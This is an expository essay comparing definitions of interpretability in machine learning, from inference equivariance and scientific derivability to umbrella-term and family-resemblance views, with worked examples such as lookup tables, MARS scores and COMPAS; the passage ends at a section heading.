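Their example is a model that describes pictures of the digits zero and one, with two inputs and one output, each coded as 0 or 1. At first nobody knows what the codes mean. Suppose the first input translates as "the digit is one", the second as "the digit is red", and the output as "the digit is even". For the input (0, 0), the model's output is 1, which translates as "even". The user can instead translate the input as "not one, not red", conclude that the digit is zero, and know from arithmetic that zero is even.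 Both methods give the same answer here, as they do for a red zero and for a one that is not red.

Under this definition, interpretability is relative to a user. Barbiero and colleagues accept that every function is interpretable in principle, since some translation and some way of reasoning would match it. Even a user who runs a copy of the model on a laptop satisfies the equation, because $h$ is then the same function as $m$. The definition therefore excludes nothing until someone limits what the user may do, and the mathematics does not specify those limits.

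Interpretability is also a matter of degree, because the two routes may agree on some inputs and not others. But the share of inputs on which they agree can be misleading. If a model approves 90% of applicants, a user who always answers "approved" agrees with it 90% of the time.

#### The cost of checking, and how concepts reduce it

Routes that agree on the training examples may still disagree on other inputs. To be certain that they always agree, a researcher with no other knowledge of the model and the user would have to compare them on every possible input, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible 10-by-10 images made of black and white pixels. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

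Barbiero and colleagues propose to check a small set of concepts instead of the raw inputs. The concepts have to keep nearly all the information that the inputs carry about the output:

$$I(Y;C) \approx I(Y;X)$$

Here $X$ is the inputs, $C$ the concepts and $Y$ the output, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Once the concepts are known, the remaining inputs must add no information about the output. Ten yes/no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, and if this condition holds, checking one combination covers every picture that has it.

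The translation also needs a condition, because any diagram would commute if every input and output were translated into the same word. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a description paired with exactly the objects it fits, and they call a translation sound if it preserves this pairing. "Red" can become the Latin "rubrum", but it cannot become "unum", which means "one" and fits different objects. Their main theorem is that a researcher can verify equivariance in fewer steps than the full table requires if and only if such a set of concepts exists, the set is smaller than the set of inputs, and the translation is sound.

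From this they derive a design for interpretable models. One part of the model compresses the inputs into concepts, a second aligns those concepts with the user's, and a third computes the output from them in small steps that each use few concepts. The small steps further reduce what a researcher has to check. If a model can combine ten yes/no concepts into one output through nine steps that each take two yes/no values, the researcher has nine tables of four rows to check, or 36 rows instead of 1,024.

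This answers the complaint that definitions give developers no guidance, but it moves much of the difficulty into the first part of the model. Someone still has to establish that the network recognises "red" correctly in every possible picture. Barbiero and colleagues explain that, in practice, developers look for a sound translation by training the model's concepts to match reference concepts. The evidence then comes from a sample, so developers lose the guarantee for every input.

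Correct outputs do not establish what the concepts mean either. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose concept "unum" is active for zeros and whose concept "nulla" (none) is active for ones. The model can still classify even numbers correctly if its final rule is also reversed. Developers need additional information to rule this out, such as a translation fixed before training. Barbiero has since moved to a new formulation. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), on which he is the corresponding author, hypothesises that four symmetries together characterise the models that a given user can interpret.

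### Two definitions for science

Physicists and engineers use machine learning to search data for equations, and often call the equations interpretable because they are short. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) reviewed 16 works on such methods. All 16 associated interpretability with sparsity, meaning a compact formula. Eight also associated it with being able to see how the equation behaves over a wide range of inputs, and only two associated it with the physical mechanism.

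Rowan and Doostan argue that sparsity is not specific enough. They imagine an experiment that measures how far the end of a beam moves, $u$, under a force $F$, and an algorithm that finds

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

where both coefficients are positive. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam becoming stiffer as it bends. The engineer also knows not to trust the equation above $F = \lambda_1/2\lambda_2$, where more force would produce less movement. Now let $F$ be the hours a student spends studying and $u$ the student's test result. The equation is just as short, but nobody can say what its terms represent or where it stops being valid. The engineer could interpret it only because of prior knowledge.

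In a second thought experiment, a substance spreads through a fluid. The algorithm finds familiar terms for flow, diffusion and chemical reaction, plus the term $\lambda_4\left|\partial c/\partial x\right|c$, where $c$ is the concentration and $x$ is the position. The last term is simple to write but corresponds to no known mechanism.

Their historical example is Kepler, whose laws of planetary motion researchers in this area like to cite as a model. His third law states that the square of a planet's orbital period $T$ is proportional to the cube of its orbit's semi-major axis. Kepler did not know why. About 70 years later, Newton could derive the law from gravity. For a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a sun of mass $M$, the gravitational force on a planet of mass $m$ has to equal the force that keeps it in its orbit:

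$$\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{4\pi^2 m r}{T^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3$$

Rowan and Doostan define a learned model as interpretable if scientists with the relevant training can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model they can derive this way. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. They conclude that Kepler's laws became interpretable only when scientists could derive them from such principles, although the form of the laws had not changed.

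Other scientists can check a derivation line by line, so a claim that a model is interpretable is easy to test. A claim that a model is not interpretable is provisional, because someone may find a derivation later. For Rowan and Doostan, the real value of sparsity is that scientists are more likely to eventually derive a short equation than a neural network. They also accept that a new basic principle would not be interpretable, because there would be nothing to derive it from.

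The second half of the definition has an awkward result for the function that engineers fit to experiments to describe how a material stores energy when it deforms. According to Rowan and Doostan, this function is interpretable even if it is an ordinary neural network, because its role in the theory is clear. But an engineer could not read from the network how the stored energy changes with a particular deformation.

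Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, avoid this result by using two terms. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and is the ability to understand or approximate how the model reaches its output. Explainability concerns its scientific content, and is the ability to connect an understanding of the model to existing knowledge. For example, astronomers describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with simple formulas whose parameters they understand, but they cannot explain why the formulas have that form. Gambhir and colleagues call such models interpretable but not fully explainable. Before Newton, Kepler's laws would have belonged in the same category. Rowan and Doostan call them uninterpretable, but the two papers differ only in how they use the word, not about the facts.

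Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to description length, the length of the shortest complete description of a model. This suggests a way to measure interpretability, but they call their own ranking of models subjective because users decide what they can interpret. They also count access to the model as part of interpretability, so a company's secret scoring formula would be uninterpretable to its customers even if it had only two terms.

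### Four hard cases

Four models show where the definitions conflict. The first is a linear model with 1,000 correlated inputs, such as a borrower's account balances on 1,000 successive days. The second is a decision tree of depth 30, which applies up to 30 yes/no tests to each case. The third is a lookup table that lists a score for each of the 1,024 combinations of the bank's ten yes/no inputs. The fourth sorts photographs of beetles by species, and only an entomologist can predict its answers.

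| Definition | Linear model | Deep tree | Lookup table | Beetle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the cause of a decision | Poor, with so many small causes | Good for a single case | Fair, by comparing rows | Unclear |
| Predicting the output correctly and efficiently | No | Yes, with the tree at hand | Yes | Only for the expert |
| Extracting relevant knowledge | Little, if the weights are unstable | Little about the whole | Almost none | Unclear |
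| Reasoning to the same answer | Yes, for a patient user | Yes, for a patient user | Yes | Only for the expert |
| Transparent structure | Simple rule, many numbers | Simple rule, very long | Simple rule, long | Up to the user |

The table omits Rowan and Doostan's definition because that definition does not depend on a model's form. Each of the four models would be interpretable under it only if the model had a place in a physical theory. A lookup table of measured stresses in a steel beam could have such a place, and would then be interpretable.

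**The linear model.** At ten seconds for each multiplication and addition, a person would need almost three hours to compute one prediction. The model therefore fails Kim and colleagues' efficiency requirement, but it satisfies inference equivariance, which sets no time limit. If the user's method is also known to be a weighted sum, checking that it matches the model takes only 1,001 suitably chosen inputs, far fewer than the exponential count, because two weighted sums that agree on those inputs agree on all inputs.

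Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. If two inputs are almost always equal, weights of 3 and 1 produce nearly the same predictions as weights of 2 and 2, or of 10 and −6, and training on a slightly different sample could replace one pair with another. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting weights that change in this way. But the weights still describe exactly how this particular model reached its decision, so Miller's definition gives no reason to ignore them.

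A decision tree of depth 30 can have 2³⁰ leaves, about 1.07 billion. In practice it has no more leaves than training cases, but that may still be 100,000. A person can follow a single case through 30 tests in a few minutes, and those tests include whatever caused the decision. Nobody can keep the whole tree in mind, so whether people can predict its output depends on whether they may consult it. Kim and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether they may.

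A complete **lookup table** passes both definitions that rely on matching the model's output, because anyone can find the right row in seconds and will never be wrong. It also helps a user see what affects the score, because they can change one answer and check whether the new row's score differs. Yet a person who has used it for a year may have no idea what generally makes a score high or low. Gambhir and colleagues call a lookup table of training data maximally unexplainable because it has no answer for new inputs and explains each point separately, with nothing in general. Only the second objection applies to a complete table, which has a row for every possible input.

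Suppose the scores in the table follow a weighted sum. Eleven numbers would then describe the same function, and a reader could quickly see which inputs matter most. If the eleven numbers are interpretable and the table is not, then correct and efficient prediction is not enough for interpretability.

**The beetle model.** Most of the definitions allow a model to be interpretable to one person and not to another, so this case doesn't contradict them. It is harder to explain why the entomologist succeeds. If the model is accurate, the entomologist may be able to predict its answers just by knowing beetles, without understanding the model at all. Inference equivariance allows this because it compares only the entomologist's answer with the model's, not the steps that led to each. A researcher could test this with photographs that the model misclassifies. If the entomologist predicts those errors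 too, they know something about the model itself.

### Whether a universal definition is possible

Barbiero and colleagues quote the claim in Kevin Murphy's 2023 machine learning textbook that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Their own definition, inference equivariance, is mathematical, so it would refute the claim only if it were also universal. They say their definition is not universal, and they do not claim to have refuted it.

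The lookup table suggests that Murphy is right about the present. It is nearly ideal for a compliance officer who has to confirm that an applicant received the correct score, but an economist who wants to know what distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones would learn little from it, so no single verdict on the table suits both. A definition could include the purpose as a variable, so that a model is interpretable to a given user for a given task if the user can complete the task with the model's help in a given time. This definition would apply everywhere, but only as a template, because researchers would still have to choose the task, and the existing definitions differ on that choice.

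The claim that a universal definition can never exist is harder to defend. To prove it, someone would have to state the conditions that such a definition must satisfy and then show that they conflict. Researchers who disagree about the concept are unlikely to agree on those conditions.

Most of the definitions serve different needs. A loan officer who checks scores by hand needs to predict the model's output, a refused applicant wants to know the cause of the decision, and an economist wants to learn about borrowers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition likewise applies only to mechanistic interpretability. Sparsity and derivability, however, conflict because both are supposed to capture what physicists want from an equation, yet a short equation that nobody can explain is interpretable under sparsity and not under derivability.

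The definitions of Kim and colleagues and of Barbiero and colleagues are similar in that both require a user to arrive at the model's answer. Kim and colleagues' definition can be tested on a sample of cases, while Barbiero and colleagues' requires agreement on every input. When there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs and no reliable concepts to replace them, a researcher who adopts Barbiero and colleagues' definition can only do what Kim and colleagues did, showing people some examples and counting how often they arrive at the model's answer.

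## Interpretability as an umbrella term

Each definition above suits some users but not others, so some researchers conclude that the field does not need a single definition. Molnar takes this view in *Interpretability*, calling interpretable machine learning "a useful umbrella term". An umbrella term covers loosely related things that need not share one defining property.

The case for an umbrella term combines three claims. First, other sciences have made progress without defining their central words. Second, things can belong together because they resemble one another in overlapping ways, even if they share no single feature. Third, researchers need precision when they describe a method or report a result, but not when they name their field. No single author makes the whole argument. Molnar supplies the label and the advice to tolerate its vagueness, and the points about definitions and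 resemblance come from philosophy.

### Molnar's blurred lines

In *Methods Overview*, Molnar gives three examples that do not fit the division between models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc methods.

The first is logistic regression, which usually counts as interpretable by design. With $p$ for the predicted probability, its formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p$$

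Few people can think in logarithms of odds, so analysts convert a weight $w$ into an odds ratio, $e^w$. A weight of 0.69 gives an odds ratio of about 2, so the odds double when the input rises by one. The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. Doubling the odds raises a probability from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. To describe the effect on probabilities, the analyst must compute further quantities from the trained model, and the same computation works for models that nobody calls interpretable.

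The second example is a boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Hundreds of trees are too many to read. But if each tree $t_m$ makes only one test, the analyst can group the trees by the input they test:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_m t_m(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(x_j), \qquad f_j(x_j) = \sum_{m \text{ tests } x_j} t_m(x_j)$$

The result has the form of a generalised additive model, with one curve per input.

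Molnar's third example is linear regression, where an analyst can calculate Shapley values from the weights. Suppose a model adds €3,000 to the price of a flat for each square metre, and the average flat has 60 square metres. For a flat of 50 square metres, the Shapley value of its size is 3,000 × (50 − 60) = −€30,000.

Molnar concludes that interpretability is a fuzzy concept and tells readers to "embrace that fuzziness" and combine approaches freely. His examples show that the border between the two categories is vague, but also that this may be harmless, because the odds ratio, the curves and the Shapley value have exact definitions whichever category they belong to.

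He also advises readers to ask whether a new approach makes the whole model interpretable, parts of it, or only its predictions. A regression with hundreds of inputs is too large to understand as a whole, but a reader can still interpret one coefficient. A program that classifies a picture by finding the most similar pictures in its collection can explain a prediction by showing those pictures.

### Two broader definitions

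Casper's blog post *EIS II*, the source of the parable about the gorilla classifier, stretches the term much further. In an earlier draft, Casper had defined an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system. Casper then lost interest in definitions, on the grounds that an engineer only needs to know whether a tool helps. The post lists several findings that it treats as the same kind of thing:

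- The model handles 85% of the data correctly.
- A small change to an input makes the model fail.
- Removing 90% of the weights lowers performance by only 2%.
- The training data has a bias that the model has probably learned.
- A particular group of neurons seems to produce a particular behaviour.

Most researchers would call only the last of these interpretability. Casper includes the others, arguing that researchers who treat interpretability as a separate category tend to judge its tools by easier standards. A commenter replied that easier standards can be useful for a while. Early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and they improved because people judged them separately. The two views are compatible if Casper's applies to an engineer who has to repair a model today and the commenter's applies to someone deciding what research to fund.

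*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) also defines the term broadly, as the use of machine learning to produce "human-understandable insights" into data, a learned model or its output. Because the definition includes data, it covers techniques that make no predictions, such as clustering, which groups cases by similarity. Researchers discovered subtypes of breast cancer by clustering measurements of gene activity, and the discovery led to new ways of diagnosing and treating the disease. Such techniques have produced some of the field's best-known scientific discoveries, but most reviews of the field leave them out.

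Allen and colleagues admit that imprecise definitions have probably contributed to disagreement about how to validate the methods. This matters because they want to use the methods for discovery, where a false result can send other scientists in the wrong direction. They therefore ask for checks on each discovery. For example, an analyst can train several types of model and check whether the same inputs are important in all of them.

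### Undefined words in other sciences

Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life and still disagree about whether viruses are alive. A common definition of a species is a group whose members can breed with one another, but this does not work for bacteria, which reproduce without mating.

The history of the gene shows how exact research can be while its central word remains vague. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909 without knowing what genes were made of. Four years later, Alfred Sturtevant published a map of genes on a chromosome of the fruit fly. He reasoned that paired chromosomes exchange segments, and that an exchange is more likely to separate two genes if they are far apart. He could therefore measure distance by counting offspring:

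$$\text{distance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{offspring with a new combination of the two traits}}{\text{all offspring}}$$

If 170 of 1,000 flies have a new combination, the genes are 17 units apart. Biologists could make and check such measurements four decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Karl Popper gave a general reason for this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that scientists read a definition such as "a puppy is a young dog" from right to left: they already want to talk about young dogs, and the definition gives them a shorter name. They could drop the word without losing any knowledge about dogs. They also could not define all their terms, because every definition uses other words. Instead, they add precision when a question requires it. In Popper's example, a geologist can study sand dunes without setting a minimum height for a dune, and can specify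 a range of heights when needed.

By the same reasoning, a bank could drop the word "interpretable" and claim only that a loan officer can work out any score by hand in five minutes.

Explanation is a closer comparison to interpretability than dunes or genes are. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) points out that philosophers have proposed theories of scientific explanation since 1948 without agreeing on one, and that the same is true of explanation in mathematics. Scientists and mathematicians have kept explaining things without an agreed theory. Räz also cautions that even if there are many kinds of scientific explanation, the same need not be true of explanations of machine learning models.

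These comparisons show that a science can make progress before it defines its central word, but not that interpretable machine learning resembles genetics in other ways. Sturtevant could check his map because, for nearby genes in the order A, B, C, the distance from A to C should roughly equal the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. People who explain predictions often have no such check, as Molnar and colleagues complained. Some uses of a word also need a boundary. A law that protects endangered species has to settle which populations count as species, and a law that required banks to use interpretable models would have to settle which models qualify.

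### Family resemblance

The second claim, that things can form a group without all sharing a property, comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who discusses it most famously in the *Philosophical Investigations*. Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reproduces the passage with a commentary. Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common. Many have winners and losers, but patience has no competing players, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it does not win or lose. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different kinds. Wittgenstein compares these similarities to those within a family, where some members share a nose and others a way of walking. He also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong because its fibres overlap, although no single fibre runs through its whole length.

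The methods in this field overlap in the same way. Permutation importance assigns a number to each input. Shapley values do too, but for a single prediction. A short decision tree can also explain a single prediction, by listing the tests that led to it, and it shows how the model works inside. A sparse autoencoder also helps explain the inside of a model, but it doesn't assign numbers to inputs and has very little in common with permutation importance.

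These methods are all supposed to help people understand models, but "understand" covers a similar variety of things. Someone who ranks inputs by importance learns a different kind of thing from someone who labels the features of a sparse autoencoder. Bordt and colleagues propose a more exact common property, the mathematical form of a summary.

Resemblance also has no natural limit, which is a harder problem. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when a feature's values are shuffled, so it resembles an ordinary accuracy test, which also measures error. An accuracy test resembles a check of the data for mistakes. Someone who keeps adding methods that resemble those already included will soon reach Casper's list.

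Wittgenstein accepted that such concepts have no fixed boundary, and said that people can draw one for a special purpose. His example was the pace, which people could use to measure a field before anyone defined it as 75 centimetres. The definition only mattered to those who needed an exact length. In the *Blue Book*, lecture notes from 1933–34, he says that the search for a common element "has shackled philosophical investigation", because it led philosophers to dismiss the particular cases that could have helped them. He would not have objected to Kim and colleagues' definition of an interpretable method, for instance, as long as they offered it for their own experiments and not as the essence of the word.

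### Precision in methods and claims

If the label is to stay loose, the claims made under it have to be exact. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes what this would require of research on a network's internals. Researchers often ask what a certain component does, or whether a certain feature is "the honesty feature". Both questions are too vague to have a definite answer, and without a precise target a good score may fail to separate a real structure from a random one. The paper asks researchers to specify three things:

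1. the exact quantity they want to estimate
2. the kinds of changes to the network that their claim is about
3. the other explanations that their evidence cannot rule out

None of these requires a definition of interpretability.

Research on decision trees shows what an exact local measure can do. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, describe algorithms that look for the tree $f$ that minimises

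$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(f, z_i) + C \times \text{number of leaves}$$

where $z_i$ is a training case and $C$ sets how much accuracy the user would give up for a smaller tree. On a classic test problem, a standard algorithm produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69% of new cases. A newer algorithm, designed to minimise this sum, produced one with 9 leaves that was right on 73%. The second tree is both smaller and more accurate, so researchers who disagree about interpretability in general can still agree that it is the better result.

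Exact claims also let researchers judge each method separately. Lee and colleagues applied their three criteria (falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction) to four families of methods. Attention maps, which show the parts of a text that a language model weights most, failed all three. Probes passed on reproducibility and got a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by people and then compute their output from those concepts, passed on falsifiability but failed on prediction. These are brief judgements by one group of researchers, but they are more useful than a verdict on interpretability as a whole because they show what needs fixing in each method.

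### One class of models at a time

Some philosophers take a position between defining interpretability universally and treating it as a loose label. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, propose to explicate interpretability, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. They would explicate it through understanding, particularly understanding a thing as a whole, which covers more than knowing why one event occurred. They care little about terminology and count as relevant some research that uses neither "interpretable" nor "explainable", such as an attempt to explain why deep networks do well on new data.

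They accept that people want different things from an explanation, but deny that this makes interpretability subjective. An applicant who was refused a loan may want to know how to get it, while a developer wants to know how the network processes its inputs. But whether a higher income would change the decision is "a matter of objective fact" regardless of who asks.

Beisbart and Räz also respond to Krishnan's proposal to pursue the aims of interpretability directly. They suggest that understanding a model, like having money, may be useful for many purposes. People save money before they know what they will buy, and a developer who understands a model may be able to deal with unforeseen problems. The comparison is only partly convincing, because money buys almost anything, while a curve showing how predictions vary with age may not help an applicant contest a refusal.

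Räz tests how far explication can go in *ML interpretability* (2024). He studies four kinds of model that statisticians regard as fairly interpretable, and asks only whether people can understand the function that the model computes, not whether that function is true of the world.

#### Linear models and trees

Räz finds that people grasp linear models and decision trees in different ways. Because the model $f(x) = 3 + 2x$ is linear, someone who sees the output rise by 2 when $x$ goes from 0 to 1 knows that it will rise by 2 with every further step. With a tree that returns 10 if $x$ is at most 5 and 40 otherwise, someone who makes small changes around $x = 2$ sees no effect and learns nothing about the jump at 5. To understand a tree, a reader starts with how it divides up all possible inputs, then looks at the value in each region.

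Linear models and decision trees share no useful mathematical property. Linear functions are continuous, but trees generally are not, and only constant functions belong to both families. A definition of interpretability based on what the two have in common would therefore cover almost nothing of interest.

#### Two more general models

The other two models are generalised additive models and multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS. MARS builds a function from terms of the form $(x - t)_+$, which is zero until $x$ reaches $t$ and then rises in a straight line. It can also multiply such terms. A small credit score of this type, with income in thousands of pounds, might be

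$$f = 300 + 4(\text{income} - 20)_+ - 0.2(\text{income} - 20)_+(30 - \text{age})_+$$

An applicant earning £40,000 scores 380 at age 35 and 360 at age 25. A reader can sort the terms by the inputs they contain to see that age matters only for applicants under 30 who earn more than £20,000, and then plot each part separately.

MARS combines the two ways of understanding a function without merging them. To choose among models of different sizes, it balances accuracy against simplicity. Its measure of simplicity adds a penalty for using many variables, which suits linear models, to a penalty for making many splits, which suits trees. According to Räz, no theory determines how to weigh the two penalties against each other.

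#### Four dimensions and no single score

Räz identifies four things in these cases that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. These do not combine into a single score. For example, a tree that makes three tests in a row can contain an interaction of three inputs, which nobody can draw as an ordinary graph, yet most people can read such a tree easily. Anyone who wanted to call a model interpretable when it passes a threshold would first need a single scale on which to set it.

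Räz calls this variety benign. He argues, against Lipton, that having different means of achieving interpretability does not make it ill-defined. Mathematicians also use different methods to prove different theorems, and they can still check whether a given proof is acceptable.

The comparison with proofs is a little too favourable. Every proof has to meet the same standard, that each step follows from earlier ones. The nearest thing to such a standard in Räz's account is that a person grasps a function if they can say how its output would change, or describe its general behaviour without calculating. Researchers can measure these abilities, but they would have to decide how much of each is enough. His four models are also among the easiest cases. Deep neural networks do badly on all four dimensions, and Räz does not claim that the same tools would work on them without further development.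 He does establish that a universal definition is not needed to say clearly what people understand about a particular class of models.

### The objection that the label covers too much

If interpretable machine learning includes clustering, correlation and every other way of learning something from data, it is hard to distinguish from applied statistics. Narrower definitions are still broad. Gambhir and colleagues, for example, count a model's documentation and the release of its code as part of its interpretability, although neither is a method of interpretation.

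A commenter on Casper's post raised a similar objection, asking for an example of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) that would not count as interpretability. One reply admitted that there were few examples, but said the term excludes most research on choosing the right goal for a system.

Defenders can accept the overlap with statistics. Bordt and colleagues welcome it and want the field to learn from applied statistics how to interpret its results. Biology's overlap with chemistry does not harm biochemistry. The main problem with a wide label is that it carries little information. If a hospital reads that a product uses "interpretable machine learning", it still does not know whether doctors can follow the model's calculations, see which inputs it relied on, or only look up its accuracy.

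### Explaining a black box and building a readable model

Rudin and colleagues object that the literature has "lumped together" two activities under the name of explainable AI, "despite a chasm" between them. One is building a model that people can read. The other is explaining a black box, a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. On their account, the term "explainable AI" dates from around 2016 and grew out of work on approximating one function by another. Readable models go back to the expert systems of the 1950s.

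Rudin and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a secret formula that courts across the United States use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and inferred that race was important in COMPAS itself. Rudin and colleagues reject that inference, but add that nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS knows exactly how it depends on race. The journalists could read their approximation, but it was a different function from the one the courts were using. A reader told only that they had "an interpretable model of COMPAS" would not know that.

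The merged term can also hide the choice between a readable model and a black box with explanations. According to Rudin and colleagues, most papers on explaining black boxes never address whether a readable model would have been as accurate. A small decision tree with only a couple of variables seems to be as accurate as COMPAS. A court that asks for an "explainable" system might receive a black box with explanations attached, when it could have had the tree.

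Molnar's point that the lines are blurred does not answer this well. In linear regression, Shapley values restate what the weights already show. For a large neural network, the reader has no short list of weights to compare the Shapley values with. The two activities overlap in simple cases but differ greatly in the cases that worry Rudin and colleagues.

A broad term can contain narrower ones. Molnar and Allen et al. both separate readable models from post-hoc methods while keeping one name for the field. Rudin et al. also use a fairly loose term for readable models. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier to understand, and say that these constraints can "differ dramatically" between domains. For example, a model of medical records may be readable because it uses few variables, but few people would find an image classifier readable because it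 used only a few pixels. They compare this variety to the many measures of accuracy. Their objection is therefore specifically to merging readable models with post-hoc methods, and authors can meet it by stating which of the two they mean.

### Results that pass from one sense to another

Because "interpretability" is used loosely, evidence for a claim in one sense of the word may also be mistaken for support for a claim in another. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues that the absence of formal foundations has harmed the field's "coherence and progress", and Barbiero and colleagues call the lack of a definition a barrier to designing better models. Dhaini and colleagues expect this lack to affect practice too. For instance, a manager and an engineer could agree to require an "interpretable" system and mean different things by it.

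The history of the word "mechanistic" provides more detailed evidence. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word in research on neural networks. The last column of the table applies each use to a probe trained by a researcher outside the mechanistic interpretability movement.

| Use of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does the probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
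| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by members of the movement | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. The movement then turned to language models, where other researchers had already spent years studying probes, attention maps and individual neurons. The contrast with saliency methods no longer separated the two groups, and it became hard to defend classifying some work as mechanistic and other work as not. A popular 2022 guide classified a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique.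 Members of the movement now also use attribution methods similar to those Olah had wanted to distinguish from his work.

The same result can therefore meet one definition of interpretability but not another. Some language models continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B" using induction heads, components that find an earlier "A" and look at what followed it. This account describes a causal mechanism, so it meets the narrow technical definition. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires explaining the full path from input to output. The account does not meet this definition because it does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it finally produces the "B".

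The risk is greater with probes. Suppose a probe fails to find applicants' religion in one layer of a company's loan model, and the company reports this as "mechanistic evidence" that the model ignores religion. A regulator who knows the narrow definition would assume that the company had intervened on the network and observed the effect on its decisions. Information about religion might still be present in another layer, or in a form that the probe could not detect.

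Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe harm to research. Critics complained that newcomers had reinvented existing tools, and that one paper had left out about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Where the two groups published mattered more than their vocabulary. Until mid-2023, the movement shared most of its research on blogs, forums and private channels, while the older community published at natural language processing conferences. An agreed definition would not have made either group read the other's work. But the label also attracted students, money and attention, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the movement with much of the field's new popularity.

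In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) raise a different worry about loosely connected research. They describe explainable AI as "far from being unified": computer scientists develop methods, philosophers analyse aims such as safety and fairness, and psychologists try to measure understanding. They accept that no single method suits everyone, but object that researchers match separate methods to separate situations and the results do not add up to an understanding of how a system works as a whole.

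They illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights influential pixels would point to the label, but would not explain why the label affected CLIP's answer more than the fruit did. Researchers who studied the network systematically found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

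This counts against Molnar's advice to mix and match, at least for people who need to know how a system will behave in new situations. Kästner and Crook want coordinated research, so a definition of interpretability would not solve the problem. They call this research "mechanistic interpretability". Their meaning is clear despite the word's history, because they specify that the research involves finding a network's working parts and testing by experiment how those parts together produce its behaviour.

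## Explanation methods as summaries of functions

Molnar's umbrella term groups methods by their purpose, which is to help people understand models, whereas Bordt and colleagues group them by mathematical form. In the 2025 version of their paper, they argue that explainable machine learning is a kind of applied statistics.

### The definition

The mean is a statistic in the ordinary sense, because it turns a million incomes into one number. An analyst can also compute the mean of a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each possible value is. Bordt and colleagues extend the idea to functions. They define a statistic of a function as a rule $T$ that returns a list of $k$ numbers:

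$$T(f,\mathcal{D},x)=(t_1,t_2,\dots,t_k)$$

The function $f$ can be any function with $d$ numerical inputs and one output, and $\mathcal{D}$ can be any probability distribution over those inputs. In practice, an analyst supplies a model $f$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of cases and sometimes one input $x$, and gets back the list.

Shapley values use all three. Bordt and colleagues write the share of input $i$ as

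$$T_i(f,\mathcal{D},x)=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}(f\mid x_{S\cup\{i\}})-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}(f\mid x_S)\Big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of inputs that leave out $i$. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when someone who already knows the inputs in $S$ also learns input $i$. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

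LIME takes a model and one input, and returns the weights of the linear model that it fits nearby. A saliency map needs no distribution. In its simplest form, it is the list of derivatives of $f$ at $x$, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that receives a different label:

$$T(f,x)=\underset{z:\,f(z)\neq f(x)}{\arg\min}\ \lVert x-z\rVert_1$$

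The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs.

Taken literally, the definition is slightly too narrow, because permutation importance compares predictions with true outcomes and so needs $\mathcal{D}$ to include the outcomes as well as the inputs. It is also much too wide, because it does not limit $k$. The bank's complete table is a list of 1,024 scores, so it qualifies as a statistic of the bank's model although it summarises nothing. Bordt and colleagues describe these methods as mapping a function to "a simpler object", but the formula does not require the result to be simpler.

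### Four steps that the methods share

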